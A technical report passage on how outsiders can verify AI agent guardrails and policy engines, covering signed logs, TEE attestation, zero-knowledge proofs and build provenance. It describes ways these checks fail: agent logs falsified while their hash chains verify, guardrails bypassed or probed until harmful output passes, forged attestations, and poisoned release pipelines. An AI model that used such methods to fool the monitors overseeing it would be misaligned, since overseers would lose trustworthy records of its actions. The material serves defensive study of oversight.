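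The cheats were detectable because they were running during the recorded game. A hidden payment rule leaves no such trace on days when nobody uses it. Auditors who check only parts of a log to save time may also miss a payment that used the rule, since a random 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it.

Haeberlen and colleagues define correct behavior as what the reference copy would do. They note that the audit still succeeds if the reference copy contains a flaw. Replaying with E would therefore miss a hidden line in the published source, though comparing the results with those of an independently written engine might reveal it.

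### False and missing records

So far the record has contained the real request, but whoever planted the line may also control the program that writes the records. That program could record an 80,000 payment as 800, and the decision to allow it would replay correctly on both engines. The program could also write no record.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether a hash chain can expose a log that was false when written. The study modified aider, a coding agent, to leave the model's reply out of its log in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in 14 others. The agent's own hash chain verified in all 28, because a chain detects only changes made after records are written, and there were none. The study also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

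Dai and colleagues compared agents' logs with a ledger kept outside the agent software and detected 64 of 66 planted alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean logs. For payments, the bank statement can serve as the second record, because it would show 80,000 leaving the account where the engine's log had 800. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts attested by the receiver of an agent's request. In several existing formats, the operator's side holds the signing key.

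Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that refuting a claim in such an audit takes less evidence than supporting it. One authenticated payment that broke the policy is enough to refute the claim that every payment obeyed it, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that no payment went unrecorded. Signatures on the submitted records can't provide that evidence, because they remain valid even if a payment is omitted.

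### Records and accountability

Even so, a signed record can still be useful because it fixes what somebody claimed. If the record of the 80,000 payment is truthful, H(P) fixes the limit at 1,000, H(x) fixes the amount, and the signature ties the decision to the operator's key. Anyone with the policy and the request can see that the payment exceeded the limit, without running any engine. The operator can't claim afterwards that the limit was 100,000 that day, or that the engine had refused.

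This use has an established precedent in PeerReview, an earlier system in which computers sign all their messages into tamper-evident logs. According to *AUDITA* (2026), PeerReview guarantees that a detected fault is irrefutably tied to the faulty machine and that a correct machine can always defend itself against a false accusation. The second guarantee is as useful to an honest supplier as the first is to its customers. Receipts help even against deletion if someone other than the operator holds them, since a customer who has kept one of Beshane's receipts can demand the matching record.

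This is a good reason to keep records, though it helps only after the money has gone and only if someone finds the bad decision. A signed record also identifies the key that signed it more reliably than the person who used the key. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) presents a design that relies on signed statements from outside services, and Salfeld-Nebgen warns that a service's leaked key undermines every condition that service vouches for. In Zhao's worked example, an audit can establish that an email broke a policy but not what the person involved intended or who is legally responsible.

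The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in its Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Zhao points out that the article that sets this requirement does not name the records that would settle a particular claim, or who should write them.

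## How can an outsider know which engine ran?

A decision record names the engine that made the decision, but the operator signs the record with its own key. An operator who runs E*, the engine with the hidden line, can put the digest of the honest engine E in every entry. Outsiders who distrust the operator need evidence that the operator cannot produce at will. The server's hardware can provide it by measuring the engine and signing the result. Alternatively, the engine's decision can come with a mathematical proof that anyone can check.

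### Remote attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner and other software. The processor keeps other programs, including the operating system, out of the protected memory, and in many designs also encrypts that memory (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026). Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

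Suppose the company runs the payment-limit engine in a TEE, and its bank wants evidence, before paying an invoice, that E allowed the payment.

1. The TEE loads the engine. The hardware, or the firmware built into it, computes a digest of what it loads. This digest is the measurement, m. The engine is not running yet, so it cannot interfere.
2. The bank sends the payment request x and a random number n. The engine applies the policy P and reaches the decision d.
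3. The engine requests a report and supplies a short value to include in it, such as u = H(n ‖ H(P) ‖ H(x) ‖ d).
4. The TEE signs m and u together, using a key that neither the engine nor the operator should be able to read.
5. The bank checks the signature. A chain of certificates links the signing key to a root certificate that the chip maker publishes.
6. The bank recomputes u and compares m with the measurement it expects for E.

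Without u, the operator could run E in a TEE but take the actual decisions from E* on an ordinary server, and the report would still be correct that the TEE had loaded E. Including u prevents this, because only the measured program can supply its value, and the published code of E always sets it to E's own decision. E* could also request a report, but that report would contain the measurement of E*. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.

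As with any digest, the bank needs the expected value of m from someone other than the company. It can look up the value in a public log or compile the published source itself. Compiling helps only if the same source always produces the same bytes.

The measurement covers only what the TEE loaded at the start. If the engine fetches its policy later, the policy digest has to go into u, as it does here. A valid report shows "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct", according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system.

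### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for AI agents that people use over the internet, and describe it in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. An agent's developer may claim to check every answer with a well-known guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and outputs. Users cannot see the server, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent's instructions, which may be a trade secret.

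The design puts the guardrail and its settings into a public wrapper program, which runs in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's form of TEE. The wrapper is a disk image with a small Linux system, libraries and a startup script. The script blocks the enclave's network access except through proxies, and starts a local server that is the agent's only route to a language model. Inputs, tool calls and outputs pass through this server, where the guardrail can inspect them. The enclave measures the wrapper before the developer's private agent loads. A user who asks for proof receives a signed document containing the measurement and a digest of the conversation, and can check it offline.

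Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running as a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. They simulated three kinds of cheating, and verification failed in 10 of 10 trials after they changed a line of the guardrail's code, 100 of 100 after they changed a random byte of the signed document, and 100 of 100 after they changed the agent's answer. These tests are useful for catching programming mistakes, but if the software is correct, hash functions and signatures make any other result very unlikely. The tests did not include attempts to break into the enclave or fool the guardrail.

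The Telegram version signs the agent's answer but not the user's question, so a developer could present an attested answer to one question as the reply to another. Including the question in the digest, as the general design allows, would prevent this.

The team also measured delays, using one guardrail for harmful content (Llama Guard 3) and one that checks facts by searching the web (Loki).

| Task | In the enclave | Without it | Increase |
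|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Answer, harmful-content test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Answer, fact-checking test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |
| Producing an attestation | 98 ms | – | – |
| Verifying an attestation | 5 ms | – | – |

The percentages are rough because response times varied widely between requests. Chatbot users would hardly notice an extra 98 milliseconds, but it would slow a rule engine considerably, since the policy check in Beshane's prototype took about a millionth of a second. An operator who needs thousands of decisions a second could collect them in a Merkle tree and attest only the root.

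The enclave needed a server costing $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run the same agent. Most of the difference comes from memory, because a Nitro Enclave has to keep its entire system in RAM. Over a 30-day month, the enclave server costs about $138 and the ordinary one about $7.50, a difference that would matter to a hobbyist but not to a company.

### What the guardrail proof leaves open

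Llama Guard 3 performed poorly in these tests. It caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.56 out of 1. Almost half of the unsafe examples would therefore have passed the guardrail, and the developer could have attached a valid proof to each.

Users can check the measurement only if the guardrail is public, so a dishonest developer can run a private copy and try different wordings until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads users with false advice and still presents a genuine proof.

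The agent is another risk, because it runs inside the enclave but is not part of the measurement. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run arbitrary commands, it could bypass the guardrail without changing m. The suggested remedy is to let developers add only text, such as instructions for the model, not executable code.

The enclave also didn't measure the classifier, Llama Guard 3. The team ran this eight-billion-parameter model through OpenRouter, an outside service, so it was never in the enclave. The attestation shows that the wrapper sent its query to OpenRouter and used the response, but not which model produced the response. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust outside services, but when an engine's decisions depend on a classifier, this leaves most of the engine unidentified. Running the classifier inside a TEE would allow the attestation to cover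 it, but would cost more.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. It provides evidence that a particular wrapper handled a particular answer, which is still more than users of an online agent normally get.

### Who has to be trusted instead

Attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in other parties. Jin and colleagues trust Amazon to measure the enclave correctly and protect the signing keys. Their approach therefore helps a user who suspects the chatbot's developer only if that user trusts Amazon.

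SEV-SNP reduces how much a customer has to trust the cloud provider's software. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists what the customer still has to trust: AMD, the cryptographic algorithms, the processor's microcode and security firmware, and whoever physically possesses the machine.

Firmware has been a weak point. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software-only attack that lets a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. It succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD accepted the finding and listed firmware updates for several generations of its server processors. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack on SEV-SNP that can also forge valid reports.

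A firmware update can repair such flaws, and because reports state the firmware version, a verifier can require a recent one. This defence fails if an attacker has the root secret behind the signatures. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracted this secret from AMD's Milan processors. The attacker can then sign a report for the compromised chip that claims whatever firmware version the verifier requires.

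### Attacks by people who can open the server

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack on TEEs that cost less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and simple soldering tools. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, and many people who relied on TEEs had for years assumed that only well-equipped laboratories could carry out physical attacks. The attacker needs access to the inside of the server and control of its operating system.

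The team extracted the keys that attestation depends on from fully updated Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a report about any program, including one that runs without protection. The team also passed the attestation for NVIDIA's protected graphics processors by presenting a report from a different computer. It broke confidentiality on AMD's newest server processors by obtaining secret keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

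The DDRop attack, disclosed in September 2026, is even cheaper. The parts cost $159 per device, not counting labour and development (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). After one brief visit to install the device, the attacker works entirely through the server's software. On Intel TDX, the researchers changed the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled to that of a legitimate one. The same attack on the payment-limit engine would give E* a genuine Intel signature over the measurement of E, and the bank's six steps would give the wrong answer.

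The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date Intel TDX system, and says earlier attacks had only read data from such systems. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD SEV-SNP is more limited.

The chip makers have responded to each attack in much the same way. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop, which a simple software patch cannot fix. Intel had earlier pointed to a stronger memory-protection mode as a partial defence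 against one of the previous attacks, but according to De Meulemeester and colleagues, that mode does not stop an attacker from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine.

The underlying weakness exists because Intel gave up some memory protection guarantees so that its server TEEs could cover up to a terabyte. Its earlier TEEs for personal computers had stronger protection but could cover only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors, so they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

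Whether the vendors' position is reasonable depends on who owns the machine. If the company rents a server from a large cloud provider, its staff cannot reach the hardware, so attestation is still decent evidence of which engine they ran. But many projects use TEEs so that strangers can run servers for one another without having to trust the machine's owner. Chuang and colleagues attacked several of these projects, including one that handles millions of dollars a month. A company that runs the payment-limit engine in its own server room has the same access to the hardware as those strangers. Its administrators control the software and can open the case, and $159 is little compared with one hidden payment of 80,000.

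### Proving where the machine is

The most practical response so far is to add evidence about who holds the machine. Each of these processors has a unique identifier, which appears in the attestation report or its accompanying certificates. In Sakurai's design, an organisation that guards its machines well signs a certificate for each processor's identifier. The verifier performs the normal attestation, then checks that the identifier matches a certificate from that organisation. An attacker who has extracted a key from a processor at home can't use it to impersonate a guarded machine, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the identifier of the attacker's own processor. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.

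Chip makers offer something similar. AMD can issue signing keys to registered cloud providers, so that a report shows which provider's machine it came from. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* presents a third scheme that combines the chip maker's signature with one from the data-centre operator.

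These certificates identify the organisation but do not show how well it guards its machines. Sakurai's analysis excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several people who could, including rogue technicians, anyone who handles the hardware during delivery, and authorities with the legal power to demand access. If the company under suspicion owns the server, its signature on the certificate adds no assurance. The bank would need a signature from a cloud provider or another party with no interest in the payments.

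Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can also divert a client to another machine after the client has verified a genuine one. None of seven methods for tying the attestation to the connection prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The attack is serious for anyone sending private data but matters less for the bank, because the value u ties the report to one decision on one request, and a diverted connection could not supply a matching report from E.

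### A proof instead of a chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank does not need to trust the hardware. The operator can run the engine on any computer, even a compromised one, and the bank checks the proof mathematically.

The usual tool is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated processor that records every step of a program's run. The software turns this record into a large system of equations that hold only if each step follows correctly from the one before. It then produces a short proof that the equations hold. The bank can check this proof without repeating the run, using the public inputs and outputs and a key that identifies the program. If the method and its implementation are sound, a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing.

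The proof can also conceal some of the inputs. For a policy engine, the statement might be:

there is a policy P such that H(P) = c and I(P, x) = d

Here I is the engine, x is the proposed action and d is the decision. The operator has published c, the digest of the policy, in advance. The bank learns that the policy with digest c gives decision d for this payment, but it doesn't see the policy.

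Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad (2026) propose a standard way to use such proofs on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs called contracts. Their July 2026 proposal, *ERC-8354*, is still a draft. Their example is a company credit card. The card network applies its fraud rules to every purchase but keeps them secret, because criminals could use published rules to avoid detection. Jin and colleagues could not avoid this risk, since their users have to see the guardrail to check it.

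In the draft, the owner of the rules runs the policy engine privately and produces a proof that the rules allow a certain action. The enforcement point is a contract called the guard, which computes a digest of the action it is about to carry out and compares it with the digest in the permission. The guard also checks that the permission has not expired or been used before, and that it refers to an acceptable version of the policy. It then verifies the proof against the programKey, a short value that identifies the engine. The action goes ahead only if every check passes. The program inside the proof must compute the decision itself, because if it accepted the decision as an input, the owner could enter "allow".

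The engine has to be a general interpreter that reads the rules as data. If each policy were compiled into its own proof program, every change to the rules would produce a new key, and operators would have to update the contracts on every blockchain that used them. With an interpreter, a rule change alters only the policy digest. The proofs take more computation to produce, because the interpreter must handle any policy.

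An old version of the policy stays acceptable for a period the owner chooses, so that other blockchains have time to update. During that period, a permission the owner has just withdrawn can still authorise actions. The owner can stop everything at once in an emergency, but cannot use that stop to withdraw just one rule.

### Running an interpreter and implementing the policy

Fatonie and colleagues distinguish two properties. Integrity means that the interpreter identified by programKey evaluated the action and returned "allow". Fidelity means that this interpreter implements the policy its owner intends. A proof under ERC-8354 establishes only integrity.

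Suppose the payment-limit engine is such an interpreter, and the key registered with the guard belongs to E*. A request for 80,000 arrives with the secret payee reference. E* returns "allow", the proof correctly shows that it did, and the guard releases the payment. Fatonie and colleagues write that an interpreter that is always wrong in the same way "is faithful to itself". The guard cannot detect the error.

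If the registered key belongs to E instead, the attack fails, because no proof can show that E allowed the payment. So the bank again has to find out which source code the key corresponds to, as it did with the measurement m. The draft recommends a public registry where developers record an interpreter's specification, its source version and how it was reviewed. According to the discussion thread for *ERC-8354*, one such registry is already running. An entry there permanently records a claim and who made it, but the claim can still be false.

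When the rules are secret, an owner who commits to a policy that allows everything will still produce valid proofs. An agent whose request fails cannot tell whether the engine applied a harsh rule correctly or a fair rule wrongly. As a partial remedy, the owner can show the rules privately to an auditor, who computes their digest and compares it with the published one.

The owner can also replace the interpreter by registering a new programKey. Owners need this ability to fix bugs, but they could also use it to switch from E to E*. The change triggers a public notice, and Fatonie and colleagues advise treating an unannounced change like a revocation.

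ERC-8354 relies on the owner of the rules to run the engine and make the proofs. Another proposal, *ERC-8366*, covers spending policies and has the agent make the proof itself, without anyone needing to trust the agent. That would suit the payment-limit engine, since the bank wouldn't need to know who ran it.

The software that makes and checks the proofs must also be correct. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) announces a tool that runs the same program on many zero-knowledge virtual machines and reports important disagreements. It looks mainly for errors that would let someone prove a false statement and errors that make a valid run impossible to prove. A verifier error that let someone prove a false statement would do as much damage as a stolen attestation key, though developers could fix it, unlike a flaw in a processor's memory encryption. ERC-8354 is at an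 early stage here, as the tests of its guard contract use a stand-in for the real proof verifier.

### The price of a proof

Proving a run takes far more computing than the run itself, but the cost has fallen quickly. The best current figures come from a blockchain infrastructure company's blog and are for Ethereum, whose developers want to prove every block of transactions. BlockEden.xyz's *Cysic Venus Open-Sources the ZK Proving Stack Making Ethereum Real-Time Verification Economical* (2026) put the best-case cost in April at about two cents a block, using sixteen high-end consumer graphics cards. A year earlier it had been closer to a dollar. If a block contains 200 transactions, two cents a block is a hundredth of a cent per transaction.

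BlockEden.xyz's *ZKsync Airbender zkVM* (2026) reports that the Airbender prover handles 9.7 million processor cycles a second on a single graphics card. An ordinary processor core runs about 3 billion cycles a second, so proving a computation is roughly 300 times slower than running it. That is tolerable for a small rule engine. If evaluating a payment takes a million cycles, Airbender could prove it in about a tenth of a second plus some fixed overhead, close to the 98 milliseconds that Jin and colleagues needed for an attestation.

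Proving that a classifier ran takes much longer. Llama Guard 3 performs about 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads. Even if each operation took only one cycle, Airbender would need about 27 minutes per token on one card, and a short conversation would take days. Proof systems designed for neural networks avoid much of this work, but Jin and colleagues still describe zero-knowledge proofs about AI models as prohibitive compared with hardware attestation. An operator whose engine consults a large model will therefore usually have to use attestation and trust the people who guard the server.

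## What does a signed build record prove?

An attestation report or a zero-knowledge proof can show a bank which compiled program made a decision. To judge how that program behaves, the bank also needs to know which source code it was built from. Build provenance is meant to provide this through a signed record, published with the engine, of the source code, settings and build service used to build it. On 11 May 2026, an attacker released 84 harmful packages with valid records of this kind, so a valid record does not prove that a package is safe.

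### An in-toto statement

Build services usually write the record as an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open standard for describing the steps of a software supply chain. The statement's subject lists files by name and digest, and its predicate makes a claim about them. For build provenance, the usual predicate format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), an open framework for judging how well a build resists tampering. A simplified statement for the payment-limit engine might look like this, with made-up values:

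```
subject:     engine, SHA-256 digest a41c
claim type:  SLSA provenance
claim:
  source:    repository pay/engine, commit 7d20
  workflow:  release.yml, branch main
  builder:   GitHub-hosted runner
  run:       318
```

The bank can compute the digest a41c from its own copy of the engine. Commit 7d20 is one exact version of the source code, which anyone can read. The statement links the digest to the commit, but anyone could write such a statement, so its value depends on the signature.

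### Sigstore's ten-minute certificates

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, ties a signature to a workflow instead of a long-lived private key that a thief could steal. A workflow is a script that a build service runs automatically, for example whenever developers release a new version. This kind of signing works on GitHub Actions, the build service of the code-hosting site GitHub.

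1. The release workflow starts on a fresh machine, called a runner, and requests an identity token. This is a short message, signed by GitHub, that names the repository, the workflow file and the branch.
2. Signing software on the runner creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature on the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the workflow. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
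4. The software signs the statement, submits the signature to the public log Rekor, and discards the private key.

A signed timestamp lets customers check years later that the signing took place within those ten minutes.

The developers have no signing key to look after. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, accepts such signatures and calls them "attestations", although they don't involve hardware. According to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), PyPI's official publishing workflow now creates them by default. Soon after the launch, Sigstore found that just over 5% of the 360 most popular projects published them.

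### Who asserts what?

To check the record, the bank finds its engine's digest in the subject and verifies the signature and the certificate. It then compares the repository, workflow and builder with the ones it expected. This comparison is easy to forget, but without it the check means little, because anyone with a GitHub account can produce a valid record for their own repository.

GitHub vouches for the identity token. Fulcio vouches that someone presented the token together with a particular public key. The statement itself comes from whatever software held the token and the private key. A valid signature therefore establishes this much:

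*Software that held an identity token for the workflow release.yml in the repository pay/engine signed a statement about the file with digest a41c.*

To conclude that the file is what commit 7d20 compiles to, we must also assume that nothing except the intended build steps could use the token or change the file.

Nobody in this chain has read the source code either. PyPI's documentation gives the example of a package that the repository pypa/sampleproject has attested. The attestation proves that the file came unmodified from that identity, but users still have to decide whether to trust the identity. They can trust the first identity they see for a project and investigate if a later release comes from another identity or has no attestation.

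Such a check would catch a supplier who compiles the engine on a private computer from a private copy of the code. The supplier cannot obtain a certificate for the public release workflow, so the record would be missing or would name the wrong builder. To hide the extra line, the supplier would have to get it through the public workflow.

### SLSA build levels 1 to 3

How hard that is depends on the build platform. SLSA defines three build levels, each of which adds to the one below.

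| Level | What it requires | What a false record would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier publishes provenance, which may be unsigned | Editing a text file |
| 2 | A hosted build service runs the build, and customers can authenticate the provenance | Running code inside the genuine build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | Defeating the service's own protections |

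Level 2 already prevents some real attacks. For example, an attacker may register a package under a name that a company uses internally, hoping that the company's software will fetch it instead of the company's own package. The attacker cannot produce a record that names the company's repository, so a customer who checks for that repository will reject the package.

SLSA lists three isolation rules for level 3. A build must not be able to access the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. It also must not be able to influence the environment of a later build or put false entries into a cache (files kept to save time on the next build) that another build uses. Moving from level 2 to level 3 shifts customers' trust from every developer who can influence the pipeline to the platform.

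### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building websites, published on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to the project's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an attacker published 84 harmful versions of 42 TanStack packages there within about six minutes. These versions stole credentials from the computers that installed them and used the credentials to infect other packages the victims maintained. The wider campaign reached more than 170 packages.

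traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces an account of the attack by Tanner Linsley of TanStack. That morning the attacker had proposed a change to the source code, as anyone may do in an open-source project. One of TanStack's workflows automatically measured how proposed changes would affect package size, and to do so it ran the outsider's code with write access to the project's build cache. The attacker left altered files in the cache, then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it. The workflow's author had foreseen some danger and given the job read-only permissions, but that setting didn't apply to the cache.

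Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. This started the release workflow, which restored the cache, including the attacker's files. The attacker's code took the identity token from the runner's memory and used it to publish directly to npm, even though the workflow skipped its own publishing step because its tests failed. A second merged fix led to the second batch of packages.

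SLSA's analysis found that the provenance on these packages was valid and accurate in what it reported.

| Question | Answer in the record | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Which builder? | A GitHub-hosted runner | Correct |
| Which repository? | TanStack/router | Correct |
| Which workflow? | release.yml on the main branch | Correct |
| Did the workflow's publishing step release the package? | None | No, the workflow skipped it |
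| Did the package contain only what the source code produces? | None | No, it also contained a 2.3 MB harmful script |

The attacker had taken over the process that produces genuine records rather than forging one from outside, so a check for the expected builder would have passed.

The same method would work against the payment-limit engine. The record for E*, the engine with the hidden line, would name the public repository and the honest commit. The bank could add a genuine hardware report showing that the server had loaded the file with E*'s digest, and every check would succeed. If the build is reproducible, someone who compiled the honest commit independently could notice that the result differed from E*.

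### Were the records "level 3"?

On the day of the attack, Kurmi (2026) of the security firm StepSecurity reported that the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance, and called this an extremely rare escalation. Several other reports described the records as Level 3. SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2.

Both sides agree that the signatures were valid. They disagree about the level, which a signature can't prove because it depends on how the build platform works. A customer who wants level 3 has to find out which builders meet that level's rules and accept records only from them. Mistakes are easy with GitHub's runners, because a project that uses them can be at either level. According to SLSA, a project on GitHub currently reaches level 3 by calling a shared, reusable workflow instead of writing its own. Customers then have to trust whoever controls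 the shared workflow.

SLSA has the stronger argument, since the attack broke all three isolation rules. But its claim that a level 3 platform would have prevented the cache poisoning is true almost by definition, because level 3 forbids it. The claim does not show whether a builder labelled level 3 obeys that rule. Linsley explains that GitHub let the workflow for outsiders' proposals and the release workflow share one cache. A reusable workflow that restored files from this cache would presumably have restored the attacker's files too. Customers should ask how a builder handles its caches, whatever level it advertises.

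### Attacks on enforcement components

Guardrails AI is a Python library that checks the outputs of language models against rules, much as a policy engine checks actions. An attacker published a harmful version, 0.10.1, on PyPI at about 6 pm Pacific time on 11 May, less than six hours after the TanStack releases. Researchers identified it within about two hours, according to the project's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026). OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), a separate entry from Google's open-source security team, attributes the harmful version to the same campaign.

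Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* summarises a longer statement from the project. An attacker stole an employee's GitHub access token and used it to start workflows in several of the project's repositories. These workflows exposed the secrets for publishing releases. Gurucul compared the harmful version with the one before it and found about 15 added lines in a single file. Whenever a program loaded the library, these lines ran and fetched more code from a server. The attacker used them to run other software, but could just as easily have changed the library's verdicts.

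LiteLLM is a gateway through which companies send requests to language models from many suppliers, which makes it a natural place for an enforcement point. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two harmful versions of it on PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, trace the attack in *Security Townhall Updates* to Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. They explain that their build process used an unpinned version of Trivy and ran it where it could read the passwords for publishing releases. Someone had already compromised Trivy, so the attacker was able to obtain those passwords through it.

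According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the early evidence suggests that the attacker then bypassed the project's build process and uploaded the files straight to PyPI. Both versions had harmful code in the gateway's main server file. That code never reached the main branch of the public source, so a customer who read that branch would not have found it. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image was set to use specific versions of its components.

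PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the harmful versions and estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetch the latest version. LiteLLM says these versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI runs the index and gives separate times for the period before the first report and the period from then until quarantine.

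Trivy's own compromise became public on 19 March. Akamai reports that the attackers had stolen an access token three weeks earlier through a workflow with the same kind of misconfiguration as TanStack's. They used one of the project's service accounts to publish a harmful release and changed 75 of the 76 version tags of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub (Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*). A tag is a name, such as "version 4", that someone with write access can move to different code. According to the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, workflows that used the same tag as before received the attackers' code.

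The accounts support different conclusions about provenance in each case.

| Project | How the attacker published | Provenance on the harmful versions |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | With the release workflow's own identity token | Valid |
| Guardrails AI | With stolen publishing secrets | Not stated, probably none |
| LiteLLM | By direct upload with a stolen password or token | Not stated, almost certainly none |

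The last two entries are inferences. PyPI ties attestations to Trusted Publishers, a scheme in which a workflow's short-lived identity replaces a stored password. PyPI reports that LiteLLM adopted the scheme after the attack. Earlier genuine LiteLLM releases presumably had no attestations either, so their absence from the harmful releases would have given customers no reason for suspicion. Guardrails AI probably also relied on a stored password or token, since its publishing secrets were stolen.

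This comparison is moderately encouraging for provenance. If LiteLLM had always published provenance and customers had required it, a stolen password would not have been enough to pass their checks. TanStack's attacker had to get code into the genuine release workflow, which is harder, although the attacker did it by combining known techniques.

### Isolated builders

SLSA recommends choosing a builder that separates the caches of different builds and prevents builds from accessing the signing identity. An observer outside the build then produces the provenance, and harmful code inside the build cannot impersonate that observer.

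GitHub has since closed part of the gap. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard download component that blocks common unsafe ways of fetching outsiders' code into a privileged workflow. Eight days later, GitHub announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) that workflows which outsiders can start may no longer write to the main branch's cache. Workflows that start when a maintainer merges a change still can, so a compromised library running in one of them could leave altered files for a later release. TanStack turned off its build caches altogether, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

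Isolation would not have protected LiteLLM's password, and an attacker who can upload directly to the registry doesn't need the builder. The attack would fail only if the registry or the customer rejected releases without provenance. Isolation also doesn't help if the hidden line is in the public source, because the record will then be accurate. SLSA has a separate source track for recording how a change was reviewed and approved, which is relevant to authorship.

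### Alerts on releases from failed runs

Both TanStack workflow runs that published harmful packages ended in failure. SLSA points out that the usual tools for checking provenance ignore this, and suggests an alert whenever a failed run has published something. It estimates that this alert could have shortened the exposure by hours.

That is probably optimistic. TanStack had no alerts of its own, but an outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes after the releases, and the team began to respond about ten minutes later. Most of the delay came afterwards, because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so the team had to ask npm's staff to remove nearly all of the harmful versions.

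An automatic block might have worked better than an alert. According to the timestamps in traeai's copy of the postmortem, the first run failed eight seconds after npm received the first batch, and the second run failed six seconds after npm received the second. A registry that held each release until its run had succeeded would have stopped both batches.

Both measures depend on the run failing. Linsley thinks it was lucky that the attacker's code broke the tests, and that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Individual releases also didn't need anyone's approval. PyPI recommends requiring this, which would make a silent release harder. But a maintainer approving a release that day would have been looking at an unrelated fix, and nothing in the source would have warned them about the cache.

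### Summary attestations

An engine may depend on hundreds of packages, each with its own provenance, scan results and review records. Few customers can check all of these. SLSA therefore defines the Verification Summary Attestation, for which a verifier the customer trusts examines the evidence, decides whether it meets a stated policy, and publishes a signed verdict. The customer then checks one signature and the name of the policy.

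This saves work, but the verdict is only as reliable as the verifier's policy. A verifier that required valid provenance from TanStack's usual repository, workflow and builder would have approved all 84 harmful versions. According to SLSA, no policy on the resulting provenance can help once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow. To reject them, the verifier would have needed other evidence, such as the outcome of the workflow run or a copy compiled independently from the same source.

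The customer also has to trust the verifier. As with a decision record, the signature authenticates the verdict but does not make it correct. If a verifier had approved a package at 19:30 that evening, the signature would still be valid after the discovery at 19:50. The verifier would therefore have to withdraw the approval, and the bank would need to check for withdrawals as well as signatures.

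### Waiting before an update

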